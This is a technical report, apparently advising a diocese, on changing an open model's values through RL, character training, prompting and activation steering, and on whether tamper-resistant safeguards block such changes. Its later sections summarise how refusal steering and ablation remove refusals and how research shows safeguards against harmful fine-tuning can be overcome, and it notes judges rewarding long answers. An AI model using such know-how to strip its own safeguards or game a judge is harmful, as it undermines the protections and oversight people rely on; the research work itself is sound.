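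$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 0.8,\ 1.272)\,A\right)$$

where $r$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds $r$ between the two limits. Once a token in a good answer has become 27% more likely, or a token in a bad answer 20% less likely, the update gains nothing by going further. This keeps one batch of scores from changing the model too much.

DeepSeek's version for R1 also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Olmo's version skips this step, which is probably better for training values. If four good answers score 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, the differences may be just noise in the judge's scoring. Olmo's method gives the best one an advantage of only 0.03, while DeepSeek's gives it 1.34, close to the 1.52 that the hospice answer would get.

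Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This should make values easier to change, but it removes a safeguard against the model learning silly ways to get high scores from the judge. Mixing tasks seems to help. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on following precise instructions, its chat quality fell, but training on a mixture of tasks improved instruction following without hurting chat quality.

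Having the machinery doesn't guarantee much of a change, as the small and uneven gains from Hwang's Christian training showed.

### Open Character Training

The character training that Maiya and colleagues published in November 2025 is a simpler way to train from written principles. It uses no RL, so the diocese wouldn't need a judge during training.

GLM 4.5 Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote the preferred answers. Some prompts came from a general dataset. The researchers wrote others by hand to bring out each statement in the constitution, and a Llama model produced more in the same style. For the final round of supervised fine-tuning, each model produced 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. All the training used LoRA, which would suit the diocese's budget.

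Adding the reflections made the character more durable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." A classifier tried to identify the character from that second response. With preference optimization alone, its score was between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect. With the reflections added, it was between 0.86 and 0.95. This is encouraging for a diocese worried that a model will abandon its outlook halfway through a conversation, although a grieving son's objections would put much more pressure on the model than "Tell me more."

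The method may work less well for moral content than for style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, five versions of the Llama model all declined, each in its own style. The researchers describe this as a change in manner rather than content, and nobody has shown that the method teaches a religion's rulings as well as it teaches a style.

The paper reports little or no effect on general ability, which slightly understates the losses. The Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, fell by about 7 points for both benign characters the researchers checked. Most other changes for those characters were small, and some scores rose. The five benchmarks didn't include programming or long tasks with tools.

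### The judge's own values

Both methods rely on another company's model to judge answers, and that model applies the diocese's principles using habits its developer trained into it. If the principles call for compassion, a judge trained to favor personal autonomy may give its highest score to the answer that defers to the father's wishes. RL would then push the model being trained towards that answer over thousands of attempts, and the rising scores would look like success.

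Olmo's default judge is a poor choice for this job. Even a much larger Qwen3 model gave weak religious counsel, and a model that can't give good counsel may not be able to identify it either. Judges also tend to rate longer answers higher. For its non-reasoning model, Ai2 had to limit the length difference between the chat answers in each preference pair to 100 tokens. Without a similar limit, a judge might rate a long, hedged answer about Sunday Mass above a short, correct one.

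Switching to the newest judge model isn't a reliable fix, since GPT-4.1 worked better as a judge than the more recent GPT-5 in Ai2's early experiments. It is more useful to constrain how the judge scores answers. For some of Olmo's chat prompts, the judge compares each attempt with a reference answer, and the diocese could have a theologian write several hundred of these. Priests could also rank a few hundred sets of answers before training starts, and the diocese could reject any judge whose rankings often differ from theirs.

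The same problem affects evaluation. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air both to write the model answers and to judge which traits the trained models displayed. A high score for "loving" therefore partly reflects how well a model matches GLM's use of the word. They acknowledge the risk of bias and circularity and recommend human raters and other judges. For the diocese, people outside the training project should mark the final test.

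### Software for RL

RL software has to coordinate the GPUs that generate attempts with those that use the scores to update the weights, and it has to send the new weights to the generating GPUs as soon as possible. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, 20 machines generated text and 8 trained on it, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. Ai2 more than tripled the speed of generation in its own software, mainly by replacing the weights while the model was still generating text, and communities get such improvements for free.

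There are several frameworks to choose from, and all of them let the user plug in a scoring rule.

| Framework | Main developer | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Open Instruct | Ai2 | Trained Tülu 3 with 405 billion parameters |
| verl | Started at ByteDance | Used for a well-known 32-billion-parameter run; its documentation covers models up to 671 billion |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Trained INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion parameters |
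| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | Documentation covers models of 70 billion parameters and more |
| TRL | Hugging Face | Documentation covers models of 70 billion parameters and more |

TRL is probably the easiest for a beginner, because it also handles SFT and preference optimization and works closely with Hugging Face's other tools. The others make more sense once a run needs many machines. Ai2 (2025) reports that the Tülu 3 run at 405 billion parameters used 256 GPUs, far more than a diocese could manage alone. Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which are harder to train efficiently. In October 2026, Ai2 released software for training them at scale.

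### Who has used these recipes to change values?

The clearest national example is Apertus. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building, and had a language model score answers to controversial questions against it. They then trained Apertus to favour the high-scoring answers. The diocese wants to do much the same with the Catechism. But much of the charter consists of principles that most developers want anyway, such as accuracy and respect, so it is a weaker test of re-alignment than a doctrine that many users reject.

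Hwang's project is the closest religious equivalent, but it is much smaller. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 changed the political behaviour of a far larger model, but companies made both, and neither published everything needed to repeat the work.

Many more projects adapt open models to add skills. Ai2 reports that Danish Foundation Models is building on FlexOlmo, a modular design that lets organizations pool expertise without pooling sensitive data. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project trains existing open models further on Southeast Asian languages. These projects may shift a model's outlook a little, since text in Danish or Thai reflects local assumptions, but that isn't their main purpose.

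Skills are easier to fund and measure than values. A ministry can see whether a model's Danish has improved, but people who want to change the model's moral outlook have to decide whose outlook to use and then defend the choice. The diocese has an advantage because it already has an agreed body of teaching and people with the authority to interpret it, both of which cities and countries usually lack.

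### How far behind are fully open models?

At the end of 2025, the best fully open reasoning model scored close to open-weight models of the same size. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, that Ettinger and colleagues report. All five models except Apertus can reason at length.

| Model | Fully open? | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
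| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Yes | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Yes | 70.3 | 78.4 | 64.0 |
| Apertus Instruct 70B | Yes | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking | No | 78.8 | 84.8 | 67.4 |

Olmo matched the Qwen models in mathematics but trailed them by about 10 points in science. The country that did the most to write down its values applied them to Apertus, which was far behind on everything shown.

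Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 eleven months earlier, but the real gap is much wider because open-weight developers have since moved on to much larger models. Kimi K3, for example, has nearly 90 times as many parameters as Olmo. Money is one reason for the difference. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA to build open AI infrastructure for science, which is generous for a nonprofit but small compared with the budgets of leading AI companies.

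The diocese could also use the recipe on a stronger open-weight model. Ai2 applied its Tülu 3 recipe to Meta's largest Llama, and Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from Z.ai. The diocese could combine Olmo's public examples and code with its own Catholic material to train the stronger model. But it would lose the ability to trace that model's existing behavior to its source, and it would need another developer to keep releasing good weights.

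## Can steering a model while it runs replace fine-tuning?

For many purposes, a good system prompt can replace fine-tuning, at least on a capable model. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, is a weaker substitute. It can change a model's tone or stop it from avoiding a political topic, but it has worked poorly for separating one moral framework from another. The diocese would still need fine-tuning if its model followed written guidance poorly, or if it wanted to publish a model that keeps its outlook when other people run it.

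The methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | What the diocese supplies | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Any model that accepts instructions, open or closed |
| Examples in context | Instructions and worked cases | The same, with room for a longer prompt |
| Activation steering | Pairs of contrasting answers | The weights, or a host that offers steering |
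| Swappable adapter | Training examples | The weights, or a host that accepts adapters |

Adapters, such as those made with LoRA, are produced by fine-tuning. The table includes them because a host can switch them on or off for each request, as it can with steering vectors.

### System prompts and worked examples

A system prompt is text that an operator puts before every conversation. The one-page guides that greatly improved religious counsel in Kadous and colleagues' test were, in effect, system prompts. The diocese can correct a mistake in such a guide in minutes. It can also include conditions, for example that the Church forbids euthanasia but permits strong pain relief that may shorten life, as long as nobody intends the death.

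Models follow some outlooks better than others. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models asked to be both left-wing and authoritarian followed the left-wing half much more reliably on social questions. More detailed descriptions of a persona moved larger models further towards the economic extremes but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A long guide to Catholic teaching may therefore work no better than a short one on a model small enough to run on a parish laptop.

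The diocese could also put worked cases into the prompt for the model to imitate. This takes no training, but the model has to read the cases again in every conversation. Twenty cases of 2,500 tokens each would cost 30 cents per conversation at Tinker's November rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Over 100,000 conversations that is $30,000, compared with $3,200 for the fine-tuning run. Hosts often charge less for text they have already processed, which would narrow the gap, but training on the cases once might still be cheaper for a busy service.

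On a closed model, all this works only within the provider's rules, and the next version may follow the guide less well.

### How activation steering works

Steering starts with pairs of answers that differ in the trait the diocese wants, such as a reply that treats Sunday Mass as an obligation and one that treats it as optional. The model processes both kinds of answer, and software records its activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting the average for the second kind from the average for the first gives the steering vector, $v$. When the model later answers a parishioner, the software replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

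$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the activations average (3, 1, 3) for the "obligation" answers and (1, 2, 3) for the "optional" answers. Then $v$ is (2, −1, 0). If the model's current activation is (1, 2, 2), steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes it to (2, 1.5, 2).

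With $\alpha = 10$, the result is (21, −8, 2). The third number hasn't changed, but relative to the activation's length it has fallen from 67% to 9%. This matters because later layers typically rescale an activation to a standard size before using it. If the third number carried information about grammar or the user's question, that information is nearly lost. The activation is also unlike anything the later layers received in training. Strong steering therefore tends to produce repetitive or irrelevant text, while weak steering has no noticeable effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people still choose $\alpha$ mostly by trial and error.

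*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, automates the first step. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method needs only a plain description of a character trait to extract a vector for it. Software can also use the vector to measure how strongly the trait is present without steering the model. The diocese could use a flattery vector to check whether fine-tuning had made its model flatter users more, and subtract the vector if it had.

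### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering did badly in the best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested about a dozen methods on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. The test used 500 concepts for each layer, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model rated each answer on how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The combined score ran from 0 to 2 and was low if any of the three ratings was low.

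Prompting scored 0.89 on average, LoRA 0.62, and steering with a simple mean difference 0.24. The best steering method, which trains its vector instead of taking an average, scored 0.54. Prompting's lead over steering was much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, which suggests that steering may fall further behind as models get better at following instructions.

These results are only loosely relevant to values. Mentioning a bridge is a different task from reasoning within a moral tradition, and the fine-tuned models learned from only 72 positive examples per concept. Steering has also improved. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) removes the parts of a steering vector that it shares with other concepts. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method scored 0.78 on AxBench's concepts, below prompting's 0.97. On personality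 traits, however, it scored 83 out of 100 to prompting's 75, and it also beat prompting on two other models. The prompts in this comparison were short, so a careful page of instructions might have done better.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides a more relevant test. It used 152 people's answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then gave each person advice on dilemmas in which values conflict. For each dilemma, the system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to that person. It then named them in a prompt, added their steering vectors, or switched on adapters trained for them with preference optimization. The table shows how closely the priorities in the advice matched the person's own and how well the reasoning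 supported the advice.

| Method | Match with the person's values (correlation) | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No customization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected-value prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and selected-value prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

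A well-chosen prompt worked as well as trained adapters and damaged the model's reasoning less. Telling the model everything about a person worked worse than telling it only what mattered for the question at hand. For a question at the deathbed, the diocese might therefore get more from a short passage on end-of-life care than from a summary of the whole Catechism. The same kind of prompt worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model, raising the correlation from 0.06 to 0.35.

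The best results came from combining methods, but language models did the scoring. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate some of the answers, the selected-value prompt raised ratings for the two chosen values by only 0.19 on a six-point scale, a change a user might barely notice. In a separate check, people rated the reasoning in the adapter-and-prompt answers 3.88, higher than the automatic judge did.

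The models matched the values of people who put care for others first best, less well for those who favoured values such as tradition and conformity, and worst for those who prized power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that values are harder to add when they conflict with the model's existing tendencies.

### Does a moral steering vector carry the right morality?

A steering vector can change a model's moral language without giving it the intended moral view. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They applied the vectors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored every answer from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework.

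Written instructions to follow either the Kantian or the utilitarian framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, for a combined change of 0.75 to 1 point. But at the highest steering strength in the main experiment, answers under the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score, and the two vectors sometimes produced exactly the same text.

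The reason lies in how people usually build such vectors. Xu and Sun compared the model's activations under "use this framework" with its activations under a neutral instruction. That difference includes the request to use some ethical framework as well as the choice of framework. The two vectors can be written as

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what separates them. The separating part made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. Steering along $d$ alone, at higher strengths, recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of prompting before the quality of the text fell too far.

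A diocese that builds its vector by comparing Catholic answers with neutral ones could therefore get one that mostly makes the model sound religious. It would do better to compare Catholic answers with answers from another tradition, and then test whether the two traditions' vectors lead to different advice. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed this kind of test, so the problem is worse for moral frameworks than for tone.

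*Where Paths Split* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It reports that editing a model at selected internal points where ethical frameworks compete can strengthen the chosen framework even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Xu and Sun steered with a similar between-framework direction at a single layer. At normal strength, this recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect, but they didn't test trained adapters or every kind of localized edit. Their main result held across 32 situations, though it relies on language models as judges.

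### Political censorship in reasoning models

Steering has worked better against narrow political evasions. In *Steering the CensorShip* (April 2025), Cyberey and Evans studied three smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. On 1,455 questions likely to offend the Chinese government, the models skipped their reasoning 60–75% of the time, compared with about 5% or less on other questions. Cyberey and Evans found a vector associated with this skipping and subtracted it in the 7-billion-parameter model. The model became more likely to reason, and in their examples it discussed subjects it had avoided before, including why the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China.

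Its answer about Taiwan changed with the strength of the steering. Without steering, it repeated Beijing's position. With moderate steering it described the question as complicated, and with strong steering it described Taiwan as an independent nation. Whoever sets $\alpha$ is therefore partly choosing the political answer, so it would be wrong to treat the steered answer as the model's hidden true opinion. The study reported these as individual examples and didn't measure how accurate the steered answers were.

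García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, got a similar result in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a refusal if it deflected the question or recited official narratives, even if it contained no phrase such as "I can't answer that". Weak steering at several layers removed nearly all the political refusals. The model kept refusing harmful requests and scored close to its original level on general benchmarks. Refusal ablation makes a similar change permanently in the weights, while a steering vector can be switched off or limited to certain requests.

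That is encouraging evidence for steering large reasoning models, but it concerns refusals. The 2026 experiments by Poole and Jahanbakhsh and by Xu and Sun tried to steer moral values, but in much smaller models. It remains unclear whether steering can give a large reasoning model a moral outlook.

One potential advantage of steering in reasoning models is that it can act on the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering only the written reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model shifted its choices between risky options about as much as steering everything it wrote. Steering the reasoning might help the diocese avoid a model that reasons in secular terms and then quotes the Catechism in its answer.

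### Side effects and combinations of values

Steering one trait often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 of the other 66. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and much of the change came from a general shift between long, explanatory answers and short ones.

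The links between traits aren't always the same in both directions. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing two vectors can't reveal this, because the result is the same whichever vector comes first. Ong and colleagues built a method that correctly predicts the direction of the larger side effects 68–78% of the time without steering the model. The diocese could use it to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

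Combining values is difficult for a related reason. Suppose we add the earlier vector (2, −1, 0) to one for a second value, such as gentleness towards people who have drifted from the Church, with the vector (−1, 2, 0). Their sum is (1, 1, 0), which pushes the model only a fifth as far in the first vector's direction as the first vector would alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two values per answer because adding more tended to dilute each one and make the text less coherent. Some combinations do work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a study that added and subtracted vectors for the Big Five personality traits.

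But the diocese also wants the model to follow Catholic teaching on dying, which depends on distinctions such as the one between relieving pain and intending death. A fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount whichever side of the distinction a case falls on. A prompt can state the rule, and fine-tuning can train the model on hundreds of cases from both sides.

### Long conversations and agent tasks

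A system prompt can lose its influence as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models can drift from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Steering shouldn't fade this way, because the software adds the vector again at every token.

The vector has to be good, though. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the assigned concept. That share fell from 93% to 80% with their method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With ordinary mean-difference steering, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. Larger models can also become repetitive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing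 Coherence* (2026), one way of steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against dismissiveness raised the share of repeated four-token sequences in a reply from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while another method stayed stable.

The users in Xenos and colleagues' test asked routine follow-up questions, which are easier for a model to handle than a grieving son's demand that it set the faith aside. Pastoral conversations may be especially hard. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated conversations with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in several areas, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character in coding and writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI.

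Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, can drift too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models unrelated questions from different points in a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps. In 17 of the models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared early in the session instead of building up gradually. A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested, though control experiments suggest that other short interruptions might also work. The diocese could repeat its guidance at intervals during a long task, but Ding and colleagues measured the models' default manner, so their results don't show whether a reminder would restore a Catholic outlook.

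### Making a prompt stronger

An owner of the weights can also strengthen a prompt without writing a longer one. For each token, the model calculates its probabilities with and without the instructions, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose the model is choosing between "obligation" and "option", and gives "obligation" a probability of 10% without the guide and 40% with it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves the 40% unchanged. Setting it to 2 gives "obligation" a weight of 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and "option" a weight of 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4, so the probability of "obligation" rises to 80%.

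This doubles the computation, because the model processes each token twice. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter to imitate the effect in one pass. The adapter has 20.6 million parameters and accepts new written instructions without retraining. With it, a 9-billion-parameter model ran at 96–99% of its original speed. The text becomes less coherent when $\alpha$ exceeds about 2, and exaggerating a prompt's effect can't teach the model what the prompt leaves out.

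### Where fine-tuning is still necessary

Steering saves the diocese less money than it seems to. It avoids the training run and may need only hundreds of contrasting answers, but human tests would cost as much as with fine-tuning. Unless a hosting company offered steering, the diocese would also have to run the model itself. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that costs far more each year than the training it avoided.

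For an assistant on the diocese's own website, a strong model with a good guide is the sensible first choice. The best models in Kadous and colleagues' test followed such a guide even after a user argued back. If the diocese only wants a warmer tone, a prompt or a well-tested steering vector should be enough. Either might also correct evasive answers on a political topic, as a short prompt did for the ablated Qwen model's answers about Taiwan.

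Fine-tuning is necessary when the model doesn't follow the guide well, as with Qwen3-235B. It is also better when users will keep pressing the model to drop its character, because the characters Maiya and colleagues trained resisted this pressure better than prompted or steered ones. Even then, the diocese should keep a short prompt, since adapters worked best with one in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment.

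The case for fine-tuning is clearest when the diocese wants to give a model away. A parish that downloads the model might load it in software that doesn't support steering, or delete the system prompt without realizing what it does. If the diocese has trained its outlook into the weights, the parish gets that outlook with the file.

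## Will tamper-resistant safeguards also block changes of values?

The tamper-resistant safeguards published so far probably won't block changes of values. The most durable ones keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, such as the biology of pathogens, and a model without that knowledge can still learn Catholic moral teaching. Safeguards that make refusals hard to train away are more likely to hinder the diocese, but they are still weak, and models with them have learned harmless tasks about as well as ordinary models. None of the studies behind these conclusions trained a protected model on new political, religious or moral views, so this answer is partly inference.

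The diocese may already be using a protected model without knowing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that some frontier developers say they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data, but that none has explained precisely what it removes.

### Training against simulated modification

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated versions of the modification it should survive. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. They fine-tune a temporary copy on harmful material for up to 64 steps, check how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the next copy will turn out safer. Then they repeat the process, up to 750 times. In simplified form, the training tries to minimize

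$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta)) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{use}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the original weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after the simulated retraining. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high if the retrained copy is unsafe, and $L_{\text{use}}$ is high if the original has lost general ability. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two. Ordinary safety training would measure $L_{\text{safe}}$ on $\theta$, so it does not account for later retraining.

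Simulating each modification from scratch takes a lot of computation, so TAR keeps its simulations short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method that needs less computation. It simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 steps of safety training. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when its two stages ran in parallel.

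### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

SEAM, the method that Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) present in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, leaves harmful retraining possible but makes it destroy the model's general ability. It does this by changing how the model's gradients relate to one another. A gradient lists how much the model's error would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model to lower this quantity:

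$$\frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient on ordinary ones. The result is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, so the quantity is −0.8. A small step of training on harmful examples moves the weights by (−0.1, 0), which raises the error on ordinary text by about 0.08. Each further step does more damage, so training the model enough to make it harmful also makes it useless. Wang and colleagues report that a ruined model is extremely hard to restore.

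### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining tend to hide knowledge that is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed material related to biological threats from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The strict version of their filter removes every document that contains at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, which they used for part of the training, uses a small classifier to choose which of these documents to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

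A developer can apply TAR or SEAM to a finished model, but would have to pretrain the model again to filter its pretraining data.

### How much retraining the safeguards withstood

The table shows results from the papers that introduced TAR and PATCHER. In each case the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful material before testing them. The unprotected models in the refusal tests had ordinary safety training.

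| Safeguard and test | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| TAR for dangerous knowledge: biosecurity questions answered correctly | 35.2% | 70.5% |
| TAR for refusals: successful attempts to get a harmful answer | 63.9% | 72.5% |
| PATCHER for refusals: harmful requests answered | 18.2% | 56.0% |

TAR did much better at suppressing knowledge than at preserving refusals. The biosecurity result is an average over 26 different fine-tuning runs, most of them 500 steps long. Guessing would score 25%. But TAR lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across three versions of the safeguard. The refusal version lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

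PATCHER's result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The protection weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew, and depended heavily on what the dataset contained. With a harmful dataset from another source, the protected model answered 37.1% of the same requests, compared with 70.4% for the unprotected one. With a harmful dataset from a third source, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%.

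Broader tests have been discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Llama with added safeguards, against nine kinds of modification. These included fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data and changing a model's activations. For each pairing of model and modification, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one modification.

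The Llama with TAR scored 0.12 lower on harmfulness than the same model without it. But its general knowledge score before any modification was only about 0.18, against 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven safeguards themselves to three models of 8 billion parameters, and none of the safeguards withstood the full range of tests. Most of their work used models of that size or smaller, but a few trials at 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

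A review of earlier work found that papers proposing a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test these safeguards, the best withstand several hundred.

Filtering has the best record, although *TamperBench* didn't cover it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. The models still had much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered ones, and the filtering hadn't reduced their unrelated abilities. The training was still cheap, since each run took about 17 hours on two chips, or $170 at the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble getting good expert material than paying for the computation.

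*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these filtered models with nine other safeguards and reported a less impressive result. In the setting where the safeguards did worst, filtering lasted longest, but the filtered model still reached 60% on biosecurity questions after about 126 steps, far short of 10,000. The others took between 20 and 66. The choice of questions may explain part of the gap, because O'Brien and colleagues left out those that a model could answer by guesswork.

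Rosati and colleagues also prove that when a safeguard works by slowing down training, someone with enough knowledge can restore the normal speed, and the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. Such a safeguard can therefore prevent accidents and discourage people with little skill or money, but it can't guarantee protection against a well-funded expert.

Filtering doesn't guarantee tamper resistance either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs an artificial case in which a model contains no harmful information, by two standard measures, but recovers the harmful ability in a single training step. Real filtered models have done far better, but the result means that a developer has to test how quickly a model relearns a subject, not just show that the information is absent.

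### What happens when the new training is harmless?

Several of these papers checked whether protected models could still learn something useful.

| Safeguard | New training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Economics texts | Economics scores rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in one model and from 58.6% to 62.8% in another |
| SEAM | Four ordinary tasks, such as classifying news and solving school mathematics problems | Three scores within 1.5 points of an unprotected model's, and one 3.3 points higher |
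| SEAM | Questions that sound dangerous but are acceptable | Refusals of safe requests fell from 16% to 8% |
| PATCHER | School mathematics, mixed with harmful examples | Mathematics scores similar to an unprotected model's |
| Pretraining filter | Wikipedia articles | The dangerous knowledge did not return |

SEAM's test with dangerous-sounding questions is the closest to what the diocese wants, because it changed the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained the protected model on 2,000 such questions, with answers from a small OpenAI model. Afterwards it still refused 98% of unsafe requests, and its general ability hadn't fallen. So a safeguard for refusals doesn't necessarily make all of them permanent. If a diocese's model declined to discuss a violent passage of scripture, the diocese could probably train it to discuss the passage.

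But that is still very different from teaching a model to give Catholic counsel at a deathbed. The economics texts mostly added knowledge, and the other tasks had little to do with moral outlook. Researchers could test changes of values more directly by training protected and unprotected models on Bhatia and colleagues' pairs of opposing answers about topics such as abortion and immigration, then comparing how far the models' stances moved. This experiment is still missing, but it would take little work because Tamirisa and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues have both published protected models.

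Safeguards could also help the diocese, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning left an unprotected Llama model with an average harmfulness score of 0.35, and one of the safeguards lowered this to 0.26. In O'Brien and colleagues' test with Wikipedia articles, filtered models still lacked knowledge of biological threats, while a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working. A diocese could train a filtered model on the Catechism with less worry that a parishioner would later get dangerous information from it.

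### When moral training could trigger a safeguard

Problems are most likely when the diocese's examples resemble the material that the safeguard treats as harmful. In the two-weight model, if the gradient on the diocese's examples is (0, 1), a training step moves the weights by (0, −0.1) and lowers the error on ordinary text by 0.06, so the Catholic training slightly helps the model's general ability. If the gradient is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the gradient on harmful examples, a step of the same size raises the error by 0.028. This damage is smaller than with harmful examples, but it would build up over a long training run.

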